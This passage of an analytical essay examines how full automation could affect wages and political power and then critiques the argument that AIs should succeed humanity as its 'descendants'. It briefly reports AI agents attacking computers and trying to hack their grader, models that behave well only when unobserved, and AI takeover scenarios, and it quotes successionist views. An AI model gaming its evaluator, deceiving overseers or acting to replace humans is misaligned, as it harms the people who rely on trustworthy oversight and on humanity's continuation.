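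Suppose an hour of computing can either produce $60 worth of drug research or process two insurance claims, while a clerk processes one claim an hour. If computing is scarce, replacing an hour of the clerk's work uses half an hour of computing that could have produced $30 worth of research, so it is worth paying her up to $30 an hour. But if anyone can buy another hour of computing for $4, a company can buy the extra half-hour for $2 and do the research as well. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in claims, but her work is now worth only $2 an hour.

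Comparative advantage protects wages only while computing remains scarce relative to its valuable uses. It also guarantees only that trading is better than not trading, not that people will earn as much as before or enough to live on. After tractors arrived, horses were still relatively good at some jobs, but most of those jobs no longer covered the cost of their feed.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most hopeful formal version of this argument. It separates bottleneck work, which is essential for economic growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace workers. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that computing might go to problems such as fusion energy, leaving large parts of the labour market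 unchanged.

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, but labour's share of national income approaches zero. For example, if wages doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1.2%.

Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he argues that companies can keep adding AI workers but can't add land or energy as easily, so each extra worker, human or machine, eventually produces less. Drago quotes Barnett's 2025 estimate of about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. In Restrepo's model, output keeps growing in proportion to computing and labour, so workers don't face these diminishing returns. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether resources that nobody can manufacture will limit economic growth.

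### What has happened to jobs so far

The effects on employment have been visible but small compared with these forecasts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for roughly 55,000 of them, about one in twenty. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary. Employers' explanations are poor evidence because they could overstate or understate AI's effect. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because that sounds better to investors, while a company that stops recruiting because of AI has no job cuts to announce.

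*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records and found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly automated tasks rather than helping people do them, and employment was affected more than pay. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology may explain some of the pattern, although the researchers tried to account for shocks to particular firms.

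Korinek says that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median real wage has grown by barely 10%. Most of that gap can't be due to recent AI, because pay was lagging behind output long before it existed.

Good wages today wouldn't refute Barnett's forecast either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified scenario, inspired by earlier economic simulations, in which wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Cheap machines make the work that still needs people more valuable, until machines can do that work too. Evidence from the early years can therefore show who is being hurt now, but it is a poor guide to where wages will end up.

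### Tools that help and machines that replace

Human labour might keep its value if people build AI that needs a human worker. Barnett and colleagues agree that AI mostly helps people at present because its abilities are limited, but they expect systems that replace workers to outcompete those that help them in the long run. In their example, a company can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but the cleaner still has to be in the room. If the company instead builds a robot that does the whole job, it can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

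Better tools can even strengthen the incentive to remove the worker. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to one hour of human work, that hour becomes the main limit on how much the company can do. But the room example assumes the robot can work unsupervised. If someone has to check every room for broken vases, a thousand robots still need many people.

Drago thinks tools could compete for longer than this suggests. There are more people who want help with their work than companies trying to replace their staff, so toolmakers can learn from more customers and improve faster. He would also train an AI on each person's knowledge and values, with its earnings going only to that person. That might protect people's incomes, but once the AI did all the work, the money would come from owning it rather than from their labour.

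He admits that the market for tools depends on ordinary people having money to spend. If automation takes enough of their jobs first, the tools may never become competitive.

Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing, who proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, executives and governments all have too much reason to pursue AI that imitates workers and too little to pursue AI that gives them new abilities. The trap is that people who lose their economic bargaining power also lose political power, and then cannot change course. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still only clay pots and horse-drawn carts, because most later wealth came from doing new things.

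This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing work, but a weaker one against full automation, in which machines would also invent.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has often enriched the people who controlled it and left workers no better off for generations. British workers' real wages, for example, rose little in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. Workers shared the gains when technology created new tasks for them and when unions and democratic politics gave them bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson also criticise automation that eliminates jobs but barely raises productivity, such as self-checkout machines, which make customers do the cashier's work.

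The historical evidence shows that institutions matter a great deal when employers need workers, but it can't show that the same institutions would protect wages if employers no longer needed workers.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) would welcome full automation anyway. In *Life after work*, they expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but most people to become much better off, because people could live on investments or government payments instead. If labour's 60% share of national income disappeared but output grew tenfold, a government could replace all the lost pay with 6% of the new output, though whether it would is a political question.

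### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms might replace workers even when doing so leaves the firms' own owners worse off. Suppose 20 identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom they also employ. Replacing one worker saves a firm 10, but that worker then spends less, which destroys 15 of demand. The loss falls evenly on all 20 firms, so the firm that made the cut bears only 0.75. Its profits change as follows for each job:

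| | The other 19 firms keep the job | The other 19 firms automate it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the job | 0 | −14.25 |
| This firm automates it | +9.25 | −5 |

Each of the 20 firms is better off by 9.25 if it automates, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they all automate and each ends up losing 5. A monopolist would keep the worker, because it would bear the whole loss of 15.

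In the paper's model, the demand lost with each job is

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Here *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products. A wage of 30, with a quarter of it replaced and two-thirds of income spent on those products, gives the 15 in the example. The model also allows for jobs that get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them, at a rate *k*. If *s* is the saving per job and *N* the number of firms, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the best share for the firms as a group is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With *k* at 20, each firm in the example would automate about 46% of its jobs, though the firms would all be better off automating none.

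Two-thirds of income is a huge share to spend on one industry's products, and car workers spend far less than that on cars. If they spent 5%, each lost job would destroy only about 1.1 units of demand, and replacing workers would raise every firm's profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in each industry reduce spending in all the others. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the trap a theory about the whole mass market rather than about any particular industry.

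The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but money that workers lose might come back as other people's spending or investment. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a different forecast of collapsing demand, points out that spending on data centres absorbs a great deal of saving and that falling prices slow the collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept much of this. They say that in an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until somebody spent or invested the extra savings, and no corrective tax would be needed. The trap appears when interest rates can't fall far enough, or when displaced workers can't borrow to get through a lasting loss of income.

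Their remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the harm done to other firms. In the example, the tax would be 14.25, turning the firm's gain of 9.25 into a loss of 5. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it would not change the firm's decision, because the firm would get the same extra sales whether it automated or not. A tax on profits would shrink the gain from automating without making it a loss. Retraining would help by getting people back into well-paid work, but if their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. If only one country adopted the automation tax, the work might move abroad. If human labour almost disappeared, the tax would have nothing left to correct, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then rely on a basic income funded from profits.

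A change in the assumptions makes the trap easier to escape. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model local firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and are deciding whether to keep their specialists. A team earns more on each sale but has to be paid even when business is slow, while automated firms pay for AI only as orders come in. Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80% of its sales after paying for AI, an automated firm keeps 60%, and the team costs 25:

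| | Sales of 140, if other firms keep their teams | Sales of 110, if other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with a team | 87 | 63 |
| Profit if automated | 84 | 66 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, and every firm earns more if they all keep their human teams. This resembles a stag hunt, so a temporary transfer from automated firms to firms with teams could restore the better outcome, which would then last without further payments. But the transfer works only while a person improves the service enough that customers will pay more for it. If AI alone becomes just as good, keeping a team only raises a firm's costs.

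### Steering with taxes, research money and rules

Korinek wants governments to encourage AI that makes workers more productive. He contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Governments could lower taxes on labour and raise them on technologies that purely replace it. They could also ask applicants for public research money how their work would affect jobs, and give workers' representatives a say in which systems a company buys.

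Existing taxes often favour machines over workers. Suppose a worker costs $34.50 an hour, made up of $30 in wages and a 15% payroll tax, and a machine does the same work for $32. The employer saves money by using the machine, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes also pay for pensions and health care, so replacing workers reduces this funding just as more people may need help. One option it considers is a tax on companies' use of AI. But if governments taxed only the use of outside models, companies would have a reason to build their own.

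Small changes in tax can tip a close decision between a worker and a machine, but protecting a $30-an-hour job from a machine that costs $2 an hour would take a tax of about $28 an hour. Customers would then be paying for work that a machine could do almost free. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. It finds that steering technology becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labour, especially where the social safety net works badly. Beyond a critical point, steering becomes less valuable and governments do better to redistribute income. Korinek suggests starting a small universal income now and having it grow automatically with income from sources other than labour.

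Steering therefore gives people time to build new institutions. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that tools can't protect every job forever, but that doesn't make it a mistake to protect many of them for twenty years.

### A different choice from the one about extinction

The premises about extinction apply less well to full automation. Extinction is permanent and harms everyone, whereas automation happens job by job and benefits many people. Patients get cheaper diagnoses, shareholders get higher profits, and someone who hates her job may be glad to lose it if she keeps the income. Governments can also compensate people who lose out, which would be impossible after extinction. Premise 4, that no benefit of building now justifies the risk, is therefore much harder to defend when the risk is only lost jobs.

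People also have longer to change their minds. A company that regretted closing its design team could hire designers again, though Banerjee and Wang point out that it would have to recruit and train them and restore its old routines. This would get harder over decades, as fewer people learned the skills.

Deciding what not to build is also harder. Thousands of products each take over some tasks, and millions of employers decide whether to buy them, so no single system marks the point at which labour loses its value. A treaty that capped computing power just below the level needed for superintelligence might still allow models that can do most office work. Aguirre's limit on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence would protect workers better, because a machine needs much the same combination to replace a whole person.

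### Whether people could still choose later

People might not be free to reverse automation even if it happens gradually. Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate their people and keep them reasonably content. People also exert influence more visibly, by voting and striking, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for their labour may matter more.

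If AI supplied the labour and the tax revenue, a government would depend less on its citizens and could ignore them. Companies enriched by AI could use their money to win laws that favoured more automation, which would enrich them further. People might lose influence even as economic growth raised their living standards, with the economy increasingly serving other ends. At worst, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. All of this could happen without any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

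*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the danger to the resource curse in many oil-rich countries, where rulers can live on oil revenue without investing in the population, and often do. In his reply to Mechanize, Drago says that the exceptions tend to be countries where citizens could credibly challenge the state, and he fears that automated repression would remove that threat. *AI & Jobs* describes a similar view, that the social contract rests on little more than people's power to strike or revolt, and adds that autonomous weapons may shift power further towards the few.

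Mechanize offers the serious answer that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale even though rich people would presumably prefer to pay less tax, which suggests that the rich have limited political power. Pensioners also do well in many democracies without working. But pensioners live among relatives and voters who do work, and their governments still depend on those workers. Nobody has seen what happens to redistribution when a state needs hardly anyone's labour. The oil states are the nearest comparison, but only a partial one, because most of them were not established democracies when the oil money arrived.

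*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People could interrupt that progress, and are best placed to do so while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes. Workers can also bargain now for a legal claim to a share of AI's profits by threatening to withhold their labour, but that threat will have little force once a machine can do the job for $2 an hour.

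## The comparison with children and later generations

The succession analogy compares AI replacing humanity to a child, heir or younger worker replacing an individual. Few people call it a catastrophe when younger workers replace older ones, or when shopkeepers leave their shops to children who may go on to sell quite different things. If the comparison is sound, the outcome that premise 1 warns about may not be so terrible, and much smaller benefits could justify the risk of building AI.

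### From mind children to descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In passages collected on the website organism.earth, he wrote that machines still needed the "parental care" of any newborn, but that within a century they would become as complex as people and then surpass them. He expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

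Moravec (1989) explained why he thought so in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. Evolution records changes in DNA and needs a new body to test each one. Animals that learn can change much faster, and language lets them pass on what they have learned. Human culture now changes far more quickly than human genes, but it still needs human bodies. Once machines can think and build better machines, DNA will be "out of a job", as Moravec put it in the book, because culture will no longer need those bodies.

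Moravec hoped people would join their artificial progeny rather than stand aside, even if that meant moving their minds into machines. He found it disappointing that the machines might upstage him and leave him staring stupidly at them while they described their discoveries in baby talk. He told the journalist Charles Platt that robots would displace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth, but he wasn't worried, because he thought the robots would love us.

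In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book, Brad Leithauser described Moravec as asking readers to redraw the tree of life, with its deepest division between organic and inorganic life instead of between plants and animals. That division would separate humans from the machines Moravec describes as their children, leaving them much further apart than a parent and child.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, turned the metaphor into an argument. He set it out in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which the magazine Quillette ran in August 2023, and in several blog posts and debates. It goes roughly like this:

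1. Every generation gives way to another with different values.
2. People accept this, and it would be unfair to stop it.
3. Something is a descendant if it inherits traits from those who came before, whether or not DNA carries them.
4. AIs inherit human culture, so they are humanity's descendants.
5. It makes sense to be wary of rivals who live alongside us, but to indulge our descendants, even strange ones.
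6. So people should indulge AIs as descendants and not fear them as rivals.

Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape their own behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. He argues that most of these human "genes" have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. For example, a baby adopted from Korea by a family in Brazil grows up speaking Portuguese. Developers are now giving AIs the same kind of inheritance, including humour, friendship, music, law and a taste for liberty. Hanson expects those AIs to pass it on to the AIs they help to build.

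Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anybody leaving Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so people living there would eventually outnumber those who stayed behind, and might even kill them. Hanson thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone on Earth out of this fear, because nobody lives in space yet and the people who eventually do will be our descendants. He says AIs will spread through the space of possible minds in the same way.

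### Whether descendants matter as such

In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally. He explains that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, things spread if they tend to cause similar things with the same tendency, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles along, their motion is technically your descendant, though a poor one because it soon stops. A computer virus that copies itself is a better one. A novel also counts, as do the novels other writers write under its influence.

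One reader objected that few evolutionary biologists would use the word "descendants" as broadly as Hanson does. He can define it as he likes, but a broad definition makes it harder to see why anybody should care about descendants. Another reader pointed out that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants. They love particular people, and they feel attached to humanity because its members have so much in common, such as the capacity for human experience.

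Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over future ones. But natural selection is only the tendency of some traits to spread, and people act against it whenever they use contraception. If people wanted descendants above all else, many more men would donate sperm.

He is right that DNA isn't what people value either. Adoptive parents love their children as much as other parents do, and a teacher without children may care a great deal about what becomes of her pupils. But these examples don't show that love follows from cultural inheritance, because the adoptive parents and the teacher know the people they care about and share a life with them. Someone could come to love an AI in that way, which would give her a reason to be kind to that AI, but not to welcome every machine trained on the same books.

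Hanson's own ranking of descendants also counts against his conclusion. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. Advanced AIs might do well on inheritance and spreading. But human children are descendants too, and an AI that killed them all would do more harm to our other descendants than anything in history. A superintelligence would also need our support less than any child does. So even someone who accepts the whole theory has to find out whether an AI is dangerous before deciding to indulge it.

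### Values or only behaviour

AIs trained on human writing pick up much of human behaviour, and Hanson expects them to pick up human values too. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased Hanson's debates about this with Katja Grace and Zvi Mowshowitz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. By Lantz's account, Hanson thinks companies will make AIs act as if they had human values because such products will sell best. Adults do much the same with children, putting them in situations where they have to act as if they shared the adults' values, and most children eventually come to share them.

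Grace thought ChatGPT could only pretend to care whether *Star Trek* was better than *Star Wars*, and only briefly. She feared a future run by a process that feels nothing and merely makes a number go up. Hanson replied that people don't know their own basic motives either. A businesswoman may not be able to tell whether she wants profits so that people will like her or wants people to like her so that she can make profits. He added that companies will supply AIs that have experiences if customers want them. Grace suspected that many customers would prefer a cook or chauffeur that felt nothing.

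When a child learns to share her toys, her parents can make a good guess at what the lesson has taught her, because she already feels pain, hunger and affection much as they do. AI developers lack this advantage. They can reward a model for behaving well during training, but quite different aims could produce the same good behaviour there. One model might tell the truth because it values honesty and another because its trainers usually catch lies, and the two might behave differently only when nobody could catch them lying.

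Carlsmith makes a similar criticism in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to claiming that AIs will have values like ours. Hanson calls the best-known nightmare scenario, an AI that converts everything into paperclips, a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour. He may be right about that, but AIs with less extreme goals could still have no use for people.

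Recent events don't settle the question. In 2026, OpenAI agents that had learned from human culture attacked other people's computers and tried to hack the program grading them. Hanson could correctly answer that students also cheat in exams. But a cheating student can't run thousands of copies of herself at once, so being wrong about her values is less dangerous than being wrong about a powerful AI's.

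### Heirs who arrive early

Hanson writes that "Today, future AIs are our descendants, not co-existing rivals." These AIs aren't rivals today because they don't exist yet. But people deciding whether to build something have to consider what will happen once it exists. A town council considering whether to invite an army to settle nearby shouldn't ignore the danger just because the soldiers haven't arrived.

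AIs would run in data centres on Earth, where they would compete with people for electricity and land. Comparing them with space settlers makes this easy to miss, because settlers on Mars would be tens of millions of kilometres away, with their own land and sunlight.

Human heirs usually take over slowly. A shopkeeper's daughter depends on her parents for years, and they come to know her well before she is stronger than they are. By the time she runs the shop, they may be glad to retire. If a stranger appeared next week, fully grown, far more capable than the shopkeeper and able to take the shop whenever he liked, the shopkeeper would see him as a competitor even if he had read all her letters.

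Hanson concedes much of this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post from spring 2023, but thinks it equally true of human descendants. He argues that cultures change roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this rate could increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. A woman of sixty might live to see people whose values were as strange to her as hers would be to someone from the eleventh century. Hanson accepts that those people could come into conflict with her generation and would be more powerful. She might hope to live quietly on her investments, but he doesn't think anyone could guarantee that.

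This argument is a good reason to worry about very fast change of any kind, but it does little to make AI more welcome, since it argues only that the alternative is also frightening. A reader pointed out that Hanson's list of differences between the two futures doesn't highlight that all humans die in one of them. Grandchildren with strange values would still be human, and would have living parents, cousins and friends they might not want to kill.

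Hanson relies on law to restrain AIs, as it restrains people now. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans will keep working if AIs hold most of the physical power. One of his readers defended Hanson by observing that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never do so because they have little else in common. AIs might be just as divided, and an AI that proposed a violent takeover to another would risk exposure. This is a fair objection to stories in which all AIs act as one. But people could still lose out while AIs competed with each other. European powers fought one another for control of North America for centuries, and its native peoples still lost most of their land.

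### Values that change without any AI

Hanson's first premise is the best supported. In the debate with Mowshowitz, he said people from the ancient world would be upset that we no longer worship their gods, that we talk back to our elders, and that we put romance ahead of duty to family. Mowshowitz thought the average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and find a lot to like. Mowshowitz himself would also be mostly content if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC spread across the galaxy, although he doesn't share those values.

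Mowshowitz and Hanson disagree about why values change. Mowshowitz thinks most people from the past would come to agree with us on questions such as slavery if they thought about them for long enough. Hanson thinks argument has had little influence. In his view, farming made people obedient and devout because farming societies needed such people, and growing wealth has since let us relax. If he is right, we have no reason to expect future values to be better by our standards.

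Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection, and he isn't sure how far human values would drift in a future without AI. But he grants Hanson's "important and uncomfortable" point that people in the distant future might come to want things that seem worthless to us, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad they left us alone, if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. He thinks our own gladness is the wrong test, because almost anyone who exists is glad that earlier people didn't arrange for someone with different values to exist instead. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be grateful that we hadn't interfered.

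The ancient Greeks might not be horrified by us if they thought it all through. If Aristotle could have understood why slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to stop later generations from abolishing it. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason did much to change people's minds. On his account, the Greeks might still be horrified by us even after careful thought. If we followed their example, we would be letting the future turn into something that would horrify us in the same way, and Carlsmith doesn't see why anyone should want that.

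So if human values would drift into worthlessness, that is a reason to influence the future more. Carlsmith adds that people may still want to leave room to learn, rather than fix their present opinions in place for ever. He also rejects Hanson's comparison of such influence to brainwashing or lobotomy. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder towards a button that will instead create Bill, who has strict moral principles, hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He admits that AI training is different, because developers repeatedly alter a mind that may already exist, and this raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

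Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what later minds will value, and thinks people who work on AI should too. Hanson goes further and thinks such control is unfair. He asks us to imagine that the engineers of 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had spent twenty years thinking before they built any. They would have learned little, because people learn about machines mostly by making them.

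That is a good argument against detailed plans for a distant future, but computer designers in 1960 could learn from their mistakes because their machines couldn't have killed them.

Hanson fears most that humanity will stop changing. Once people learn to coordinate against frightening technologies, he thinks, they may forbid one after another until civilisation stays in the solar system and slowly decays. He would prefer a galaxy full of weird descendants. But people have more than these two options. Americans stopped building many nuclear plants and still went on to invent the smartphone. A society could refrain from building superintelligence for fifty years and still let its descendants differ from it as much as they liked.

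### Favouring one's own kind

Some opponents of AI successors want their own kind to continue, but don't claim that humans are objectively better. They accept that it would be hard to defend a theory on which only beings made of flesh can have valuable lives. Similarly, a father doesn't love his son for being kinder than other boys. He would refuse to exchange him for a kinder one, and he doesn't have to prove to a neutral judge that his son deserves to stay.

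This preference also doesn't require strangers to love his son. Each family can favour its own members while agreeing that other families may do the same. Almost everyone can also agree that humanity shouldn't disappear. Someone who reasons like this can accept enormous changes over time, as long as each generation approves of the next and isn't pushed aside.

Critics call this preference for humans a bias. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson attributes some of the fear of AI to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind. The comparison with racism is uncomfortable, because racists also say that they prefer their own kind, and being born with an instinct doesn't justify it. People try hard to suppress many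 instincts, such as the urge to hit someone who insults them.

A preference for humans should be judged by what it leads people to do. A woman may love her own children best, but that doesn't entitle her to starve her neighbour's. In the same way, partiality towards humans wouldn't excuse cruelty to AIs that can suffer. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and those who share his fears are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds, even if they run on silicon. They are afraid of what AIs might do. Carlsmith says it isn't bigotry to protect your babies from Bob if he likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power.

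In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines that scientists discover an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and that people might just be able to stop it. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are. Alexander bets that even Page would side with humanity. He thinks it would be very odd to call a Native American racist for wanting to stop English colonists from wiping out their people. He bases his view on the rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on species.

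This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks people should submit to a violent replacement. It doesn't cover a peaceful one, in which people prefer the company of AIs, have fewer children each decade and eventually die out without any violation of their rights. Only partiality, or some other reason to value human life in particular, counts against a peaceful replacement. A person who feels no such partiality isn't making a logical mistake, but she has no authority to decide for the billions of people who do feel it.

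### What a worthy successor would need

Support for AI successors is now called successionism and has an organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, wanted the guests to consider a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company said he would be content if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing.

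Other guests wanted something milder. Transhumanists hope to extend and improve human beings, perhaps by uploading their minds, which is close to what Moravec wanted for himself. A biologist at the symposium was keen to merge people with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes moderate successionists, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, from more extreme ones. It also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to start a religion that worshipped an AI god. Vox calls successionism highly influential and no longer a fringe view. The guests mostly agreed with one another, so the party can't show how many people hold the view elsewhere, but some of them build AI.

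Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences far better than any of ours, he asks, why shouldn't we let it? Supporters conclude that it would be wrong to hold such machines back or make them serve human values.

Alexander is more doubtful and lists what he would want to see first. He would want AIs to be conscious, because otherwise there might be nobody left for whom anything could go well. He would like there to be many separate individuals rather than one vast mind, and he would want them to care about art, science and philosophy, which a machine designed solely for one goal might not. He would be most willing to accept them if they didn't take over by force.

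Alexander doubts that merging with AI offers a way around these requirements. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a human working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects minds that combine humans and AI to fall behind in the same way.

Hanson instead requires a successor to be adaptive. In an interview that Faggella introduces in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. Unless humanity radically changes course, he expects the present world order to collapse and something more adaptive to replace it. But an adaptive successor isn't necessarily a worthy one. Rats and influenza viruses are highly adaptive, and few people would want either to inherit the Earth. If Hanson is right about what survives,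 Alexander's successors might not last long among competitors that spent no time on music.

No one can yet check whether an AI is conscious, the requirement that matters most to Faggella and Alexander. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Hanson himself told Grace that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. So a successionist who wants consciousness to survive has a strong reason not to hurry, since a mistake could end it permanently. Alexander thinks the AIs he could accept won't appear by default, and that making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one that people can trust to decide humanity's fate.

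### An idea that comforts people who expect to lose

Jan Kulveit (2025) asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He argues that AI leaves people with beliefs that are painful to hold together. An engineer may know the arguments that AI could kill everyone, work every day to make it more capable, and still want to see herself as the hero. Other people are sad that machines will outdo them at the things they are proud of, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this at once, because the engineer can see herself as a parent of the next stage of life, and people outdone by machines can see the machines as their heirs.

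Kulveit thinks such an ideology can draw on many existing ideas, including the comparison with children. He quotes Richard Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, as saying that we guide and teach our children but don't treat them as machines to control. Laurin's experiments fit this account, since they suggest that people view a change more favorably once they are sure it is coming.

Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, and he says that isn't his aim in the main part of his essay. People can believe something true because it comforts them. Opponents of AI successors may also take comfort in the thought that humans are special. Kulveit also says that other ideas, including the belief that it's better for the good guys to build AGI, relieve the same tension and are more common among developers. His account is most useful as a warning that an engineer should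 take extra care in checking an argument that makes her job seem heroic.

His direct objections are stronger. He accepts that some future humanity might wisely decide to hand over to machines. But he thinks successionists often defend that modest claim and then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He wants people to become wiser first, individually and together. He also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity soon would have to force or trick them.

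### Why a good heir isn't a compulsory one

Even if AIs turned out to be conscious, curious and kind, and remembered their makers fondly, the analogy with children would show only that people could face replacement without despair, not that they had to build their replacements. A couple who would make excellent parents may decide not to have children, and their decision deprives no child of anything.

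Faggella's flame is the best attempt to turn permission into a duty. If AIs could have vastly better lives than ours, refusing to build them might waste an enormous amount of value. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a duty to create happy lives, but even if people do, that duty gives them no reason to rush. Hanson imagines our descendants filling the nearest million galaxies for at least a billion years. A century is at most a ten-millionth of that time, so waiting that long would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good successor by even a tiny fraction of one percentage point. Hanson could reply that a delay probably won't improve the outcome, and that a world that gets used to refusing may never agree to build a successor. But that would be a prediction about politics, which the comparison with children doesn't support.

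The comparison also gives no reason to think that people lack a choice. Parents must eventually give way to their children because they will die whatever they decide, but nothing similar forces humanity to build superintelligence. Moravec ended his book by describing people as creatures of blind evolution who had gained partial sight and could now guide the process "if we choose". Hanson fears that "The world may well vote to stop this change", which suggests he thinks people could stop it.

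## A person's death and the end of humanity

A woman of seventy is far more likely to die in the coming year than a woman of twenty, because bodies wear out. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but its age doesn't bring its end closer, because new people keep replacing those who die. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, though a plague or an asteroid could still kill everyone. An individual also gets successors whether or not she wants them, because other people keep having children, while superintelligence will succeed humanity only if people build it.

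A person can't prevent her own death, so making peace with it is different from making peace with AI replacing humanity, which other people would have chosen to bring about.

### Four kinds of successor

Ordinary life has several kinds of succession, and they leave people very different amounts of choice.

| | Who chooses | Whether anyone can refuse | What refusing costs | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
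| A parent gives way to a grown child | Nobody | No, because the parent will die anyway | Clinging on costs goodwill and gains a few years | The child and everyone else |
| A younger worker displaces an older one | The employer | The employer can, but the older worker usually can't | The employer pays more or gets less work done | Both workers and everyone else |
| A founder names an heir | The founder | He can refuse to name one, but not to leave | A fight for control, and perhaps the company | His staff, his family and everyone else |
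| A couple decide whether to have a child | The couple | Yes, either of them can | The family life they would have had | The couple and everyone else |
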